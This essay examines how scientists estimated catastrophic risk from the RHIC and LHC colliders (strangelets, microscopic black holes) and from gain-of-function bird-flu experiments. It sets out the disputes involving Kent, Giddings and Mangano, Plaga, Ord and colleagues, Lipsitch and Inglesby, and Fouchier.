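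Dar and colleagues described their limit for RHIC as "fool-proof". Kent, playing devil's advocate, found several ways it could fail. They had assumed that strangelets moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light survive collisions. If the true threshold is half that, the bound is eight times weaker. More seriously, strangelets might decay. One that lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years could begin consuming the Earth, but would decay in space long before it became part of a star.

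When Busza and colleagues revised their report in 2000, they accepted this last point and credited Kent and Wagner, whose letter had started the controversy. They also noted that the Moon's survival was still evidence against short-lived strangelets, because one created there would immediately have matter to absorb. A dangerous strangelet would therefore need one unlikely property to be consistent with the evidence from stars and another to be consistent with the evidence from the Moon. They called this combination contrived, but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

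### "A comfortable margin of error"

In the first version of the report, Busza and colleagues sounded much more confident about their bounds. For two of the weaker lunar cases, they calculated that if RHIC produced one dangerous strangelet on average, the Moon should already have produced 10,000 in one case and 50,000 in the other. They wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent showed what was wrong with that reasoning. A collider that produces one dangerous strangelet on average has a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The calculation ruled out a risk that high for RHIC. But if the risk were 10,000 times smaller, then in the weaker of the two cases the Moon should have produced one dangerous strangelet instead of 10,000, and it would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The calculation therefore could not rule out a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that RHIC would destroy the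 Earth. Kent wrote that "no sane person" would offer the public such a bound as a comfortable margin, and guessed that the committee had simply been confused.

The revised report improved the lunar bounds tenfold, to the figures in the table, and dropped the reassuring phrase. Busza and colleagues wrote, "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit," and thanked Kent for correspondence about risk. They relied on the theoretical arguments, which they had always considered sufficient.

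Kent then calculated how many expected deaths the new bounds allowed in a population of six billion. The strongest bound, 1 in 50 billion, allowed 0.12, and the weakest, 1 in 100,000, allowed 60,000. The weakest bound is not reassuring, even though the true figure may well be zero.

Kent considered the revision adequate as science but not as public policy. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original report, and to Kent's knowledge Brookhaven had not sought approval again or told the press that the case had changed. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original. The committee could fairly answer that its conclusion had never depended on the bounds alone, but the laboratory and outside commentators had used those bounds to reassure the public.

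### How small is small enough?

Nobody had decided beforehand what level of risk would be acceptable. Kent tried to derive one from British rules on radioactive waste, which aimed to keep the chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. That limit amounts to 0.000005 expected deaths a year. With a world population of six billion, a chance of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year that everyone dies gives the same number of expected deaths. Counting future generations as well, Kent arrived at 10⁻²².

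Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test". An asteroid big enough to wipe out humanity arrives perhaps once in 100 million to a billion years, so an artificial risk below about 10⁻⁹ a year would pass. The bound from exploding stars, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, narrowly fails even this test. Kent found the reasoning unconvincing anyway, since the fact that everyone alive will die within about 120 years would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year.

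The strictest of these limits is ten trillion times lower than the loosest, so anyone who picks a limit after seeing the bound can probably find one that gives the desired answer. Kent therefore wanted limits agreed in advance. Well before an experiment was due to start, researchers would study whether it could meet them, with help from experts who had no stake in the result. For RHIC this might have meant more theoretical work and some cautious trials before the full programme. Kent accepted that such a policy could delay or prevent some interesting experiments.

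### Evidence that only survivors can see

RHIC started up in 2000. Five years later, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the argument from cosmic rays ignored the observer selection effect. Even if the vacuum collapsed in a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone able to ask the question would be living in a region that had so far escaped. Ord and colleagues consider it significant that the collider had operated for those five years on the basis of a flawed safety report.

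To assess the risk from strangelets and black holes, Tegmark and Bostrom could look at objects whose destruction would have left us alive, such as the other planets and the many stars that have lasted more than ten billion years. The Moon's survival is weaker evidence, because if a strangelet had converted it and the conversion had ended in a huge explosion, nobody on Earth would have been left to notice. A collapse of the vacuum would leave no such evidence, because it would spread at the speed of light and destroy us as soon as we could detect it.

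They avoided this problem by using the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose that half of all habitable planets formed five billion years after the Big Bang and half at nine billion, and that the vacuum collapses in any given region about once every billion years. The later planets have to avoid a collapse for four billion years longer, so their chance of surviving until observers appear is about 55 (e⁴) times smaller, and only about one observer in 56 would live on a late planet. If collapses came only once every ten billion years, about 40% of observers would. We live on a late planet, which is evidence that collapses are rare.

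Tegmark and Bostrom replaced the two dates with a realistic history of planet formation and found that the average time between collapses is more than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and more than 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. They rounded this to an upper bound of one in a billion per year for any natural disaster that would permanently sterilise the Earth. Using the Brookhaven report's claim that nature triggers such events at least a thousand times more often than accelerators could, they concluded that the risk from accelerators is below 10⁻¹² a year.

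Kent objected to both steps in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. A strangelet or an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so early disasters of that kind would not make late-forming planets rarer, and the Earth's age is not evidence of how often they happen. The objection is correct, but it does not affect the argument about vacuum decay, and in the longer version of their paper Tegmark and Bostrom use the Earth's formation date only for that case.

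The factor of a thousand is harder to defend. Kent notes that on the Brookhaven committee's most conservative assumptions the factor is only ten, which would raise the bound for accelerators to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. To keep the bound at 10⁻¹², somebody would have to show that the chance of those assumptions being true is well below one in a trillion, and nobody had. Tegmark and Bostrom called 10⁻¹² "reassuringly small". At that bound, expected deaths are at most about 0.006 a year, but the bound is a thousand times higher than the limit Kent had derived from the rules on radioactive waste.

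## The Large Hadron Collider: "no risk", and the chance that the safety argument is wrong

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a ring 27 kilometres around, under the French-Swiss border at CERN. Physicists designed it to collide protons at a combined energy of 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), seven times what any earlier machine could reach. As it neared completion in 2008, some people feared it would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN answered that there was no conceivable danger, and gave no number. Much of the later argument was about how far to trust CERN's reasoning.

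### Why a collider might make black holes

If Einstein's theory of gravity holds at the smallest distances, the LHC cannot make a black hole. Two protons collide there with about as much energy as two mosquitoes, and the gravity between them is far too weak. But in the late 1990s some theorists proposed that space has extra dimensions, too small for us to notice, and that only gravity spreads into them. At distances smaller than the extra dimensions, gravity would then follow the law

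force ∝ 1 / *r*^(*D* − 2),

where *r* is the distance between two particles and *D* is the number of dimensions, counting time as one. With the usual four dimensions, halving the distance makes the force four times stronger. With six, it makes the force 16 times stronger. At the tiny distances that LHC collisions reach, gravity might become strong enough for two quarks to form a black hole. One prediction was that the machine would make up to one a second.

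Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and shrink, and that small ones shrink fastest. One made at the LHC should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Quantum mechanics also gives a more general reason to expect it to decay. A heavy object breaks up into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and no conservation law would keep a black hole made from two quarks from decaying.

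But nobody had observed Hawking's radiation. The physicist William Unruh, who had questioned it in 2004, called Hawking's derivation "nonsense" in 2007 but the effect itself "almost certainly right". Theorists had proposed using colliders to test whether black holes evaporate, and Ord and colleagues recount that this led critics to ask whether evaporation could be assumed. CERN's 2003 safety report had assumed it, so the case for the collider's safety seemed to rest on a theory that the collider might test.

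### The argument from old stars

Giddings and Mangano (2008) set out to remove that dependence in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They supposed that Hawking was wrong and worked out what would follow.

The safety argument began with cosmic rays. A cosmic-ray proton that hits a proton at rest needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match a collision at the LHC. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least that energy have struck the Earth, about a hundred thousand times the number of collisions planned for the LHC, so if the LHC can make black holes, cosmic rays have already made them here.

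The Earth's survival is not enough to show that black holes made at the LHC would be harmless, because cosmic rays would produce fast ones, as with strangelets on the Moon, while the LHC would produce some slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Most would start with an electric charge, because quarks have one, and a charged black hole would slow down as it passed through matter. The Earth would stop those with a mass below about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both have lasted for billions of years, so charged black holes must be harmless.

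A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity. It would hit about one particle on its way through the Earth and fly out the other side. So the survival of the Earth and the Sun is not evidence that neutral black holes are harmless.

Giddings and Mangano therefore had to ask what a slow, neutral black hole from the LHC would do. Most of these would still escape into space, but the two physicists assumed that the Earth would trap some. They then calculated the shortest time in which a trapped black hole could grow large enough to threaten the planet, treating rock as a fluid that falls freely into it.

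| Number of dimensions | Shortest time for dangerous growth |
|---|---|
| 5 (most dangerous version) | About 300,000 years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years, depending on the black hole's mass |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years |

The Sun has about five billion years left, so only the cases with five or six dimensions need a further argument. In those cases the extra dimensions are large, and gravity stays unusually strong out to distances of 20 nanometres or more.

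For these, Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. A massive white dwarf is dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole, which would then grow about 19,000 times faster than inside the Earth. A black hole that could consume the Earth in five billion years could therefore consume the star in under 300,000.

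Many white dwarfs can't serve as evidence because their strong magnetic fields drain energy from cosmic rays before the rays reach the surface. Giddings and Mangano listed eight that are heavy enough and have weak enough fields. Four are at least about 100 million years old, and the other four are at least a billion years old. If dangerous black holes were possible, the ones created by cosmic rays should have destroyed all eight stars long ago.

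They added a similar argument from neutron stars, which are denser still. A neutron star's magnetic field is too strong for most cosmic rays, but a cosmic ray could hit a companion star and make a neutral black hole that then flew into the neutron star. They trusted this argument less, because it depends partly on what share of cosmic rays are protons rather than heavier nuclei. Overall, they concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

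### An official verdict in words

CERN's official review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), appeared at the same time. It relied on the white dwarf argument to assess the risk from black holes, and found "no basis for any conceivable threat" from the machine. Four of the five reviewers, including Mangano, worked at CERN, so the review was not an independent check on the paper it relied on most.

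The LHC also collides lead nuclei, in the ALICE experiment, and the fear was that these collisions would create strangelets. Dar and colleagues had asked for a better safety argument than their own, and by 2008 Ellis and colleagues had one, based on data from Brookhaven. Collisions there had produced particles in the proportions expected from a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees, and a strangelet would melt at a small fraction of that temperature. Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making one to that of producing an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot and would have fewer protons and neutrons to build a strangelet from, so the LHC was less likely to make one than the Brookhaven collider, which had already run for years.

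The Brookhaven reviewers had published upper bounds, and Kent had shown that the weaker ones guaranteed little. Ellis and colleagues gave no probability, perhaps partly because the argument from white dwarfs does not supply one. It rules out dangerous black holes if it is right, but gives no clue to how likely they are if it is wrong. Any number would have had to include a guess at the chance that the physics was mistaken. Without a number, though, the public could not tell whether "no conceivable" meant one in a million or one in a trillion trillion.

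In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) shows that the wording of the safety verdict also became stronger as it moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano had found no significant risk, and Ellis and colleagues found no conceivable danger. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then wrote of "proof" and of "excluding any possibility" of danger. Astronomical data that Giddings and Mangano had called "solid" became "irrefutable". Nobody had found new evidence between one document and the next.

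Johnson wrongly accuses the committee of inventing an appeal to the Sun that Giddings and Mangano never made. They did make it, for charged black holes. But the complaint about tone is fair. Johnson also reports that John Ellis, the review's first author, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews had been a "foregone conclusion", which suggests that CERN did not regard the question as open.

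### Plaga's objections

In August 2008, seven weeks after the paper on white dwarfs came out, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga posted a reply, *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga 2008). He called the paper excellent but argued that it left two gaps.

Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that evaporate immediately and ones that never evaporate. Plaga used a published model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which a small black hole radiates very weakly at first and more strongly as it grows. In Plaga's example, a black hole trapped in the Earth reaches about a kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. By then it gives off energy as fast as it takes in matter, so it stops growing but keeps radiating. It would release the energy of about 12 megatons of TNT every second, nearly as much as a Castle Bravo explosion. It would destroy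 CERN if it were near the surface, or overheat the planet if it were deep underground.

The same black hole inside a white dwarf would add less than a millionth of the Sun's light, too little for astronomers to notice. Old white dwarfs could therefore contain many such black holes, so their survival would not prove that the collider is safe.

Giddings and Mangano replied to Plaga within three weeks in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). They calculated that a black hole of the size Plaga described should emit about a tenth of a microwatt, 10²³ times less than Plaga's figure. In their view, Plaga had applied a formula relating mass to size in ordinary four-dimensional spacetime to a case where extra dimensions make it badly wrong. As a result, Plaga's black hole radiated far more power than Hawking's theory predicts, although the scenario was supposed to make it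 radiate less.

Plaga replied that the formula came from Casadio and Harms, and that Giddings and Mangano were simply insisting on the standard theory. That reply does not explain why weakened radiation should come out so strong. In 2009 Casadio, Harms and a colleague studied the question and argued against catastrophic growth. Plaga pointed out that they had assumed an extra dimension of about a thousandth of a millimetre, when experiments still allowed one 44 times larger. On Plaga's reading of their equations, anything above about 15 thousandths of a millimetre would permit runaway growth. So the model's inventors had not covered every size that experiments allowed, but they did not share Plaga's conclusion.

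The other gap concerned the lightest black holes. Giddings and Mangano had assumed a minimum mass, below which physicists have no reliable theory of how a black hole behaves. Plaga objected that the LHC might make lighter ones. If those interacted with matter more weakly than expected, they could pass through a white dwarf as others pass through the Earth, and the eight stars would provide no evidence about them. Giddings and Mangano did not mention this objection in their reply. The objection includes no mechanism for a disaster, but it does show that the calculation rests on an assumption nobody could check.

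Plaga proposed that CERN raise the collider's energy in steps of about a factor of two, look for warning signs before each step, and stop if a long-lived black hole appeared. Plaga did not predict a catastrophe or ask CERN to abandon the machine. CERN did restart the collider at half the planned energy, but it did so to protect the equipment after an electrical fault in September 2008 tore part of the machine from its anchors in the floor.

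### In court and on television

Walter Wagner, whose letter had started the scare over Brookhaven, and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in 2008. The court had no authority over CERN, so they argued that the US government, which had helped to pay for the LHC, had to produce an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because the American share in the project was too small to give the court jurisdiction, but she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, ruling that the plaintiffs' fear was too speculative to give them standing.

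In Germany, a plaintiff tried to make the government use its seat at CERN to stop the collider from running at full power. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to take the case in 2010 because the complaint had not coherently explained how the harm would happen. Neither court decided whether the LHC was safe.

Wagner also appeared on the American satirical programme *The Daily Show* in 2009 and put the chance of disaster at about 50-50, reasoning that it would either happen or not. But not knowing which of two things will happen is no reason to think them equally likely. A lottery ticket will either win or lose, and its chance of winning is far below 50%. Wagner's reasoning also contradicts itself. It puts the chance of any disaster at 50%, but it also gives 50% each for black holes, strangelets and a collapse of the vacuum, and if those three are independent, the chance of at least one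 is 87.5%.

Johnson, a law professor, considered whether a judge could have assessed the LHC's risk better, and found that the usual legal tools failed. American courts can order a temporary halt if a case raises serious questions and the plaintiff has far more to lose than the defendant. The end of the world outweighs any delay to an experiment, so the ruling depends on whether the questions are serious, and a judge cannot check the physics. Expert witnesses don't solve the problem, since most people qualified to testify have careers that depend on particle physics. Courts also ask whether a theory is generally accepted among scientists, but here the complaint was that those same scientists had misjudged the risk.

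Weighing costs against benefits did not help either. The American judge Richard Posner had tried this for the Brookhaven collider, assuming a one in a million chance of extinction over ten years and valuing the loss at $500 trillion in present money:

$2.1 billion (benefits) − $1.7 billion (costs) − 1/1,000,000 × $500 trillion = −$0.1 billion.

The machine was therefore not worth running. Johnson then raised the guessed value of the research from $250 million to $350 million a year, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a profit of $1.1 billion. At $5 million a life, which is closer to what economists infer from the extra wages people demand for dangerous work, the expected loss is $30 billion. Johnson did not vary the one-in-a-million chance, which was as much a guess as the other figures.

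Johnson's alternative is for judges to examine the assurance of safety instead of redoing the physics. They would look for weak theoretical foundations, faulty scientific work, credulity or neglect, and bias. Courts have some experience judging most of these. But nearly every large scientific project would show some bias, and a judge would still have to decide how much was enough to justify a halt.

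### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the same concern into arithmetic. Suppose that a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. To get the chance that matters to everyone else, call the catastrophe *X* and call the statement that the argument is sound *A*. Then

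P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term of the sum is the chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens, and the second is the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens.

Say there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening. Then

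P(*X*) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change the answer. If the report had called the catastrophe impossible, the first part of the sum would be zero and the answer would still be one in a million. The same applies to Bethe's "impossible" and CERN's "no conceivable danger".

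Correcting for the chance that the safety argument is wrong matters only when the stated probability is tiny. If a report gives a 10% chance, adding one in a million makes almost no difference. The correction nearly always raises a tiny probability, because a number already close to zero cannot fall much.

### How often are scientists wrong?

To show that one in a thousand is a reasonable figure for P(not *A*), Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. In a large medical database, the rate was about 6 in 100,000, but other researchers had estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for fraud rather than error, but many flawed papers are never retracted, so they treated the retraction rate as a minimum for the share of papers that are flawed.

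They then distinguished three ways an argument can fail. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The model may leave something out, as the designers of Castle Bravo did with lithium-7. Or the calculation may contain a mistake. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug 1 or 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. From such figures they judged that an error rate of one in a thousand per simple calculation was not unreasonable.

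Small chances of error add up in a long argument. Dar and colleagues used exploding stars to put an upper bound on the risk, in an argument with about 30 steps. If each step has one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. That is over 100,000 times the bound it was meant to establish, which was 2 × 10⁻⁸ for ten years of running.

These error rates come from medicine and may not suit physics, as Ord and colleagues partly acknowledge. A more serious problem is that most mistakes don't overturn a conclusion. The Brookhaven reviewers made an arithmetic slip over black holes, but it didn't change their conclusion. If "not *A*" includes every such slip, flawed arguments are common, but the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is correspondingly lower. That chance is higher if "not *A*" covers only mistakes that overturn the conclusion, but these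 are much rarer than the rates of misprints and retractions suggest. The formula requires the same definition of a flaw for both numbers.

### What keeps the second term small

When a safety argument fails, people are left with whatever they had reason to believe without it. For the LHC, that was already reassuring, because several unlikely things would all have to be true for black holes to be dangerous. Space would need extra dimensions of the right size, and the black holes would have to survive even though quantum mechanics implies that they shouldn't, and somehow lose their electric charge.

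Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the argument from white dwarfs alone, *A*, has one chance in 1,000 of being wrong. Suppose also that the extra dimensions have one chance in 100 of existing, that black holes then have one chance in 1,000 of being stable, and that stable ones have one chance in 10 of becoming neutral. Multiplying the last three gives one in a million for P(*X*|not *A*), even if disaster is certain once all three conditions hold. The second term is then one in a billion. These figures are all guesses, and a tenfold error in each would change the product a great deal. But anyone who argues for a much higher figure has to say which of the conditions is more likely than assumed here.

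Further arguments also shrink the term, and shrink it more if they are independent. Two independent arguments that each have one chance in a thousand of failing have one chance in a million of both failing. If the second fails one time in ten when the first has failed, the chance of both failing is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case in this way. The first argument is that black holes would evaporate. If that is wrong, black holes probably cannot shed their charge either, because physicists derive both effects from similar principles, and charged black holes would stop in the Earth and the Sun. A mistake about evaporation would therefore make the next argument stronger. The white dwarf argument covers the case in which black holes are stable and neutral after all, and it depends mostly on well-tested physics and on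 stars that astronomers can see. Plaga's point about the lightest black holes matters because it identifies a way the arguments could fail together. If physicists do not understand gravity at the smallest scales, they could be wrong both about whether a black hole evaporates and about whether a star would stop it.

Critics of the formula say it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a pencil to do that, so dropping it is no more likely to cause a disaster than not dropping it. They also apply the formula to their own argument, and conclude that even if that argument has a 90% chance of being wrong, the report's figure of one in a billion should rise to about one in ten million.

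### Was the collider dangerous?

Ord and colleagues did not estimate the risk from the LHC. They asked how small the second term would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires

P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*) ≤ 1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

If the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument. They stressed that the numbers were only illustrations, and called for a group that included more than physicists to study the question before anyone treated the safety report as final.

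The case for a low P(*X*|not *A*) was stronger than they acknowledged, because there are reasons to doubt that stable, neutral black holes could exist at all. On the invented numbers above, P(*X*|not *A*) is over a thousand times below their limit. Their demand for an open estimate was still reasonable, because CERN had asked the public to accept a verdict without one. Kent would also have pointed out that a limit of 1,000 expected deaths is very generous.

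CERN did not commission such a study. Shortly before the planned start, Ellis told colleagues that the best way to end the argument was to get the LHC working, and that within weeks everyone would know the review had been right. Johnson objects that Ellis must have known that a few weeks would not be enough to show this. In the most dangerous cases that Giddings and Mangano considered, a black hole might grow unnoticed for thousands of years.

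The LHC produced its first collisions in November 2009 and has run at 13 TeV or more since 2015. That record provides almost no evidence against slow-growing black holes. It does count against Plaga's scenario, in which the explosion would follow within a fraction of a second, but it is weak evidence by itself if disaster strikes at random. By the rule of three, a run without disaster cannot rule out a 95% chance of disaster in another run of the same length.

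Better evidence comes from physicists at the LHC's two largest detectors, who have looked for the burst of particles that an evaporating black hole would release and found none. A stable, neutral black hole would escape undetected and carry away energy, but searches for missing energy have found no sign of extra dimensions either. These results do not rule out every version of the theory, but they make the first condition for a disaster less likely than it seemed in 2008, when some theorists expected the LHC to produce a black hole every second.

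None of this automatically applies to a more powerful collider. Physicists have proposed a 100 TeV machine, with about seven times the energy of the LHC. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) recalculate how many black holes it could make, how many the Earth would trap and what the existence of dense stars rules out. They exclude stable black holes that carry a charge. For neutral ones, the safety argument again depends on white dwarfs and neutron stars.

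## Gain-of-function experiments: estimates of an accidental pandemic that differ by orders of magnitude

Researchers estimating the risk of an accidental pandemic had past accidents to count, unlike physicists studying whether a collider could make a dangerous black hole. Laboratory workers sometimes catch the germs they study, and the US government keeps records of these infections. In December 2014, two public health researchers used those records to estimate that a laboratory experimenting on bird flu had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Six weeks later, a virologist who did such experiments used the same records to estimate that the chance for his own laboratory was less than one in 33 billion a year.

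### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2015 it had killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu studies. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic and which mutations to watch for. This kind of work is called gain-of-function research because the virus gains an ability, though the term also covers many harmless experiments.

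At a conference Fouchier described the result as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both teams' papers and wanted key details removed before publication. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results in this way. The board later changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers had agreed to pause such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts.

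In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals.

### From one infected worker to a pandemic

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause and wanted a full risk assessment before it ended. They offered a short calculation to show that such an assessment was possible.

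They began with US laboratories licensed to handle the most dangerous germs. Between 2004 and 2010 these reported four infections of workers at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of protection. All the licensed laboratories together had run for 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate was

4 / 2,044 ≈ 0.2% per laboratory-year.

The true rate at level 3 was probably higher, because the 2,044 years include laboratories at other levels, and no separate figure was public.

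Next they needed the chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak that nobody could stop. One detailed simulation gave 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two steps gives

0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

per laboratory-year. A second set of records, from the government's own infectious disease institute, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about 1% for each full-time worker per year, and it leads to a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per worker.

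Past flu pandemics have infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would kill between 1% of those infected, if it were much weaker than H5N1, and 60%, if it were as deadly as H5N1 appeared to be. With seven billion people alive, that means

7 billion × 24% × 1% ≈ 17 million deaths

7 billion × 38% × 60% ≈ 1.6 billion deaths.

The paper gives a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion for an accidental pandemic. The 2 million looks like an error, because the paper's final estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year fits a lower figure of 17 million. Only a death toll near the upper end would be a global catastrophe in the sense used here. Most of the range in expected deaths comes from the death rate, which varies sixtyfold, while the chance of uncontrolled spread varies twelvefold.

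Lipsitch and Inglesby invited others to challenge these numbers and listed reasons the estimates might be too high or too low. The risk could be lower because most such experiments take place in laboratories with more protection than level 3 requires, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the records came from the United States, and other countries might have laxer standards, which would make the risk higher there.

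### How Fouchier got to 33 billion years

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier accepted the method but objected that the records described ordinary laboratories. At his own laboratory, workers handled the virus only inside airtight boxes, through gloves fixed to the front. All workers had been vaccinated against H5N1, and they worked in pairs when handling animals. After any possible exposure, they would take the antiviral drug oseltamivir and go into quarantine.

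He gave a number to each of these differences and multiplied the numbers together. The table converts his figures to one laboratory with ten workers to make them comparable with those of Lipsitch and Inglesby.

| What Fouchier changed | How much it lowers the estimate | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses (there were none), and count people instead of laboratories | 14 times | No cases in the records does not mean a rate below one case |
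| Airtight boxes, training, work in pairs | 10 times | No data support the figure of ten |
| Vaccination prevents infections | 3 times | Many workers in the records were already vaccinated |
| The drug prevents infections | 5 times | It helps only if somebody notices the exposure |
| Vaccination and the drug make an infected worker less contagious | 100 times | More like 5 to 8 times, if everything works |
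| Quarantine | 100 times | No data, and again somebody must notice |
| The virus suits ferrets better than people | 2 times | The experiments were meant to show what could happen in people |
| **All together** | **about 40 million times** | |

The first four changes reduce the chance of an infection from 0.2% to one in a million per year. The other three reduce the chance that the infection spreads from between 5% and 60% to at most 3 in 100,000. The product is

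10⁻⁶ × (3 × 10⁻⁵) = 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per year,

or once in 33 billion years. Fouchier called this risk "negligible", since the Earth is only about five billion years old. Strictly, he was describing an infection that spreads to at least one other person, which might still die out before becoming a pandemic.

The contagiousness and quarantine factors together account for a factor of 10,000 in the 40 million. Fouchier based the contagiousness factor on studies of how much virus treated people give off, and the quarantine factor on the idea that a quarantined worker would meet one person, or nobody, instead of about 100 in five days. Neither factor comes from a count of accidents.

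### Whose accidents count?

All four infections in the US records involved bacteria. Fouchier argued that virologists work differently, so the right starting point was less than one infection in 2,044 laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* that they knew of no evidence that bacteriologists have more accidents. They also objected that he had excluded the bacterial infections but still counted the years of bacterial work.

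Even if Fouchier had used the right years, a clean record would not show that the rate was below one in 2,044. By the rule of three, the upper bound is 3 / 2,044, or 0.15%, which is not much lower than the 0.2% he was trying to replace. If only a quarter of those years had involved viruses at biosafety level 3, the bound would be 0.6%. Fouchier could still be right that virus laboratories are safer, but the records are too short to show it.

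Counting people instead of laboratories also lowered Fouchier's figure. The 2,044 laboratory-years corresponded to about 70,000 person-years of access, or 34 people per laboratory, while his laboratory had ten. But many people with permission to enter a laboratory rarely do. The infectious disease institute had counted hours of actual work, and its rate of 1% a year per full-time worker was about 700 times higher than the rate Fouchier started from.

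People also miss infections, or assume they were caught outside the laboratory. But some incidents that alarm the public pose no danger. Virology Blog relays Fouchier's example of a computer crash, which a high-security laboratory must log as an incident even though nothing escapes.

The most worrying precedent is also disputed. In 1977, a flu strain that had disappeared two decades earlier came back and spread around the world. According to Virology Blog, the strain probably did come from a laboratory, but a vaccine trial is as likely a cause as an accident. Fouchier pointed out that containment was poor at the time, so the episode is weak evidence about the risk from a modern laboratory. Either way, work with flu viruses may already have caused one worldwide outbreak.

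### Safeguards that fail together

Fouchier multiplied the effects of the safeguards together, which assumes that each one works just as well when the others have failed. But the drug and the quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure, much as the two pumps in the reactor example depended on one electrical supply.

Suppose, leaving vaccination aside, that one exposure in ten goes unnoticed. Out of 1,000 exposures that would each cause an infection, workers notice 900 and take the drug, which prevents 80% of those infections. That leaves 180 infections from noticed exposures and 100 from unnoticed ones. Nobody treats or isolates those 100 workers, who make up more than a third of the infected. Even if the other 180 never infect anyone, the drug and quarantine have made an average infection only 2.8 times less likely to spread. Fouchier's figure for vaccination, the drug and quarantine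 together was a factor of 10,000.

The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the problem does not depend on it. The drug removes infections that people noticed, so the remaining ones are disproportionately unnoticed. Fouchier would have needed the chance of spread among those.

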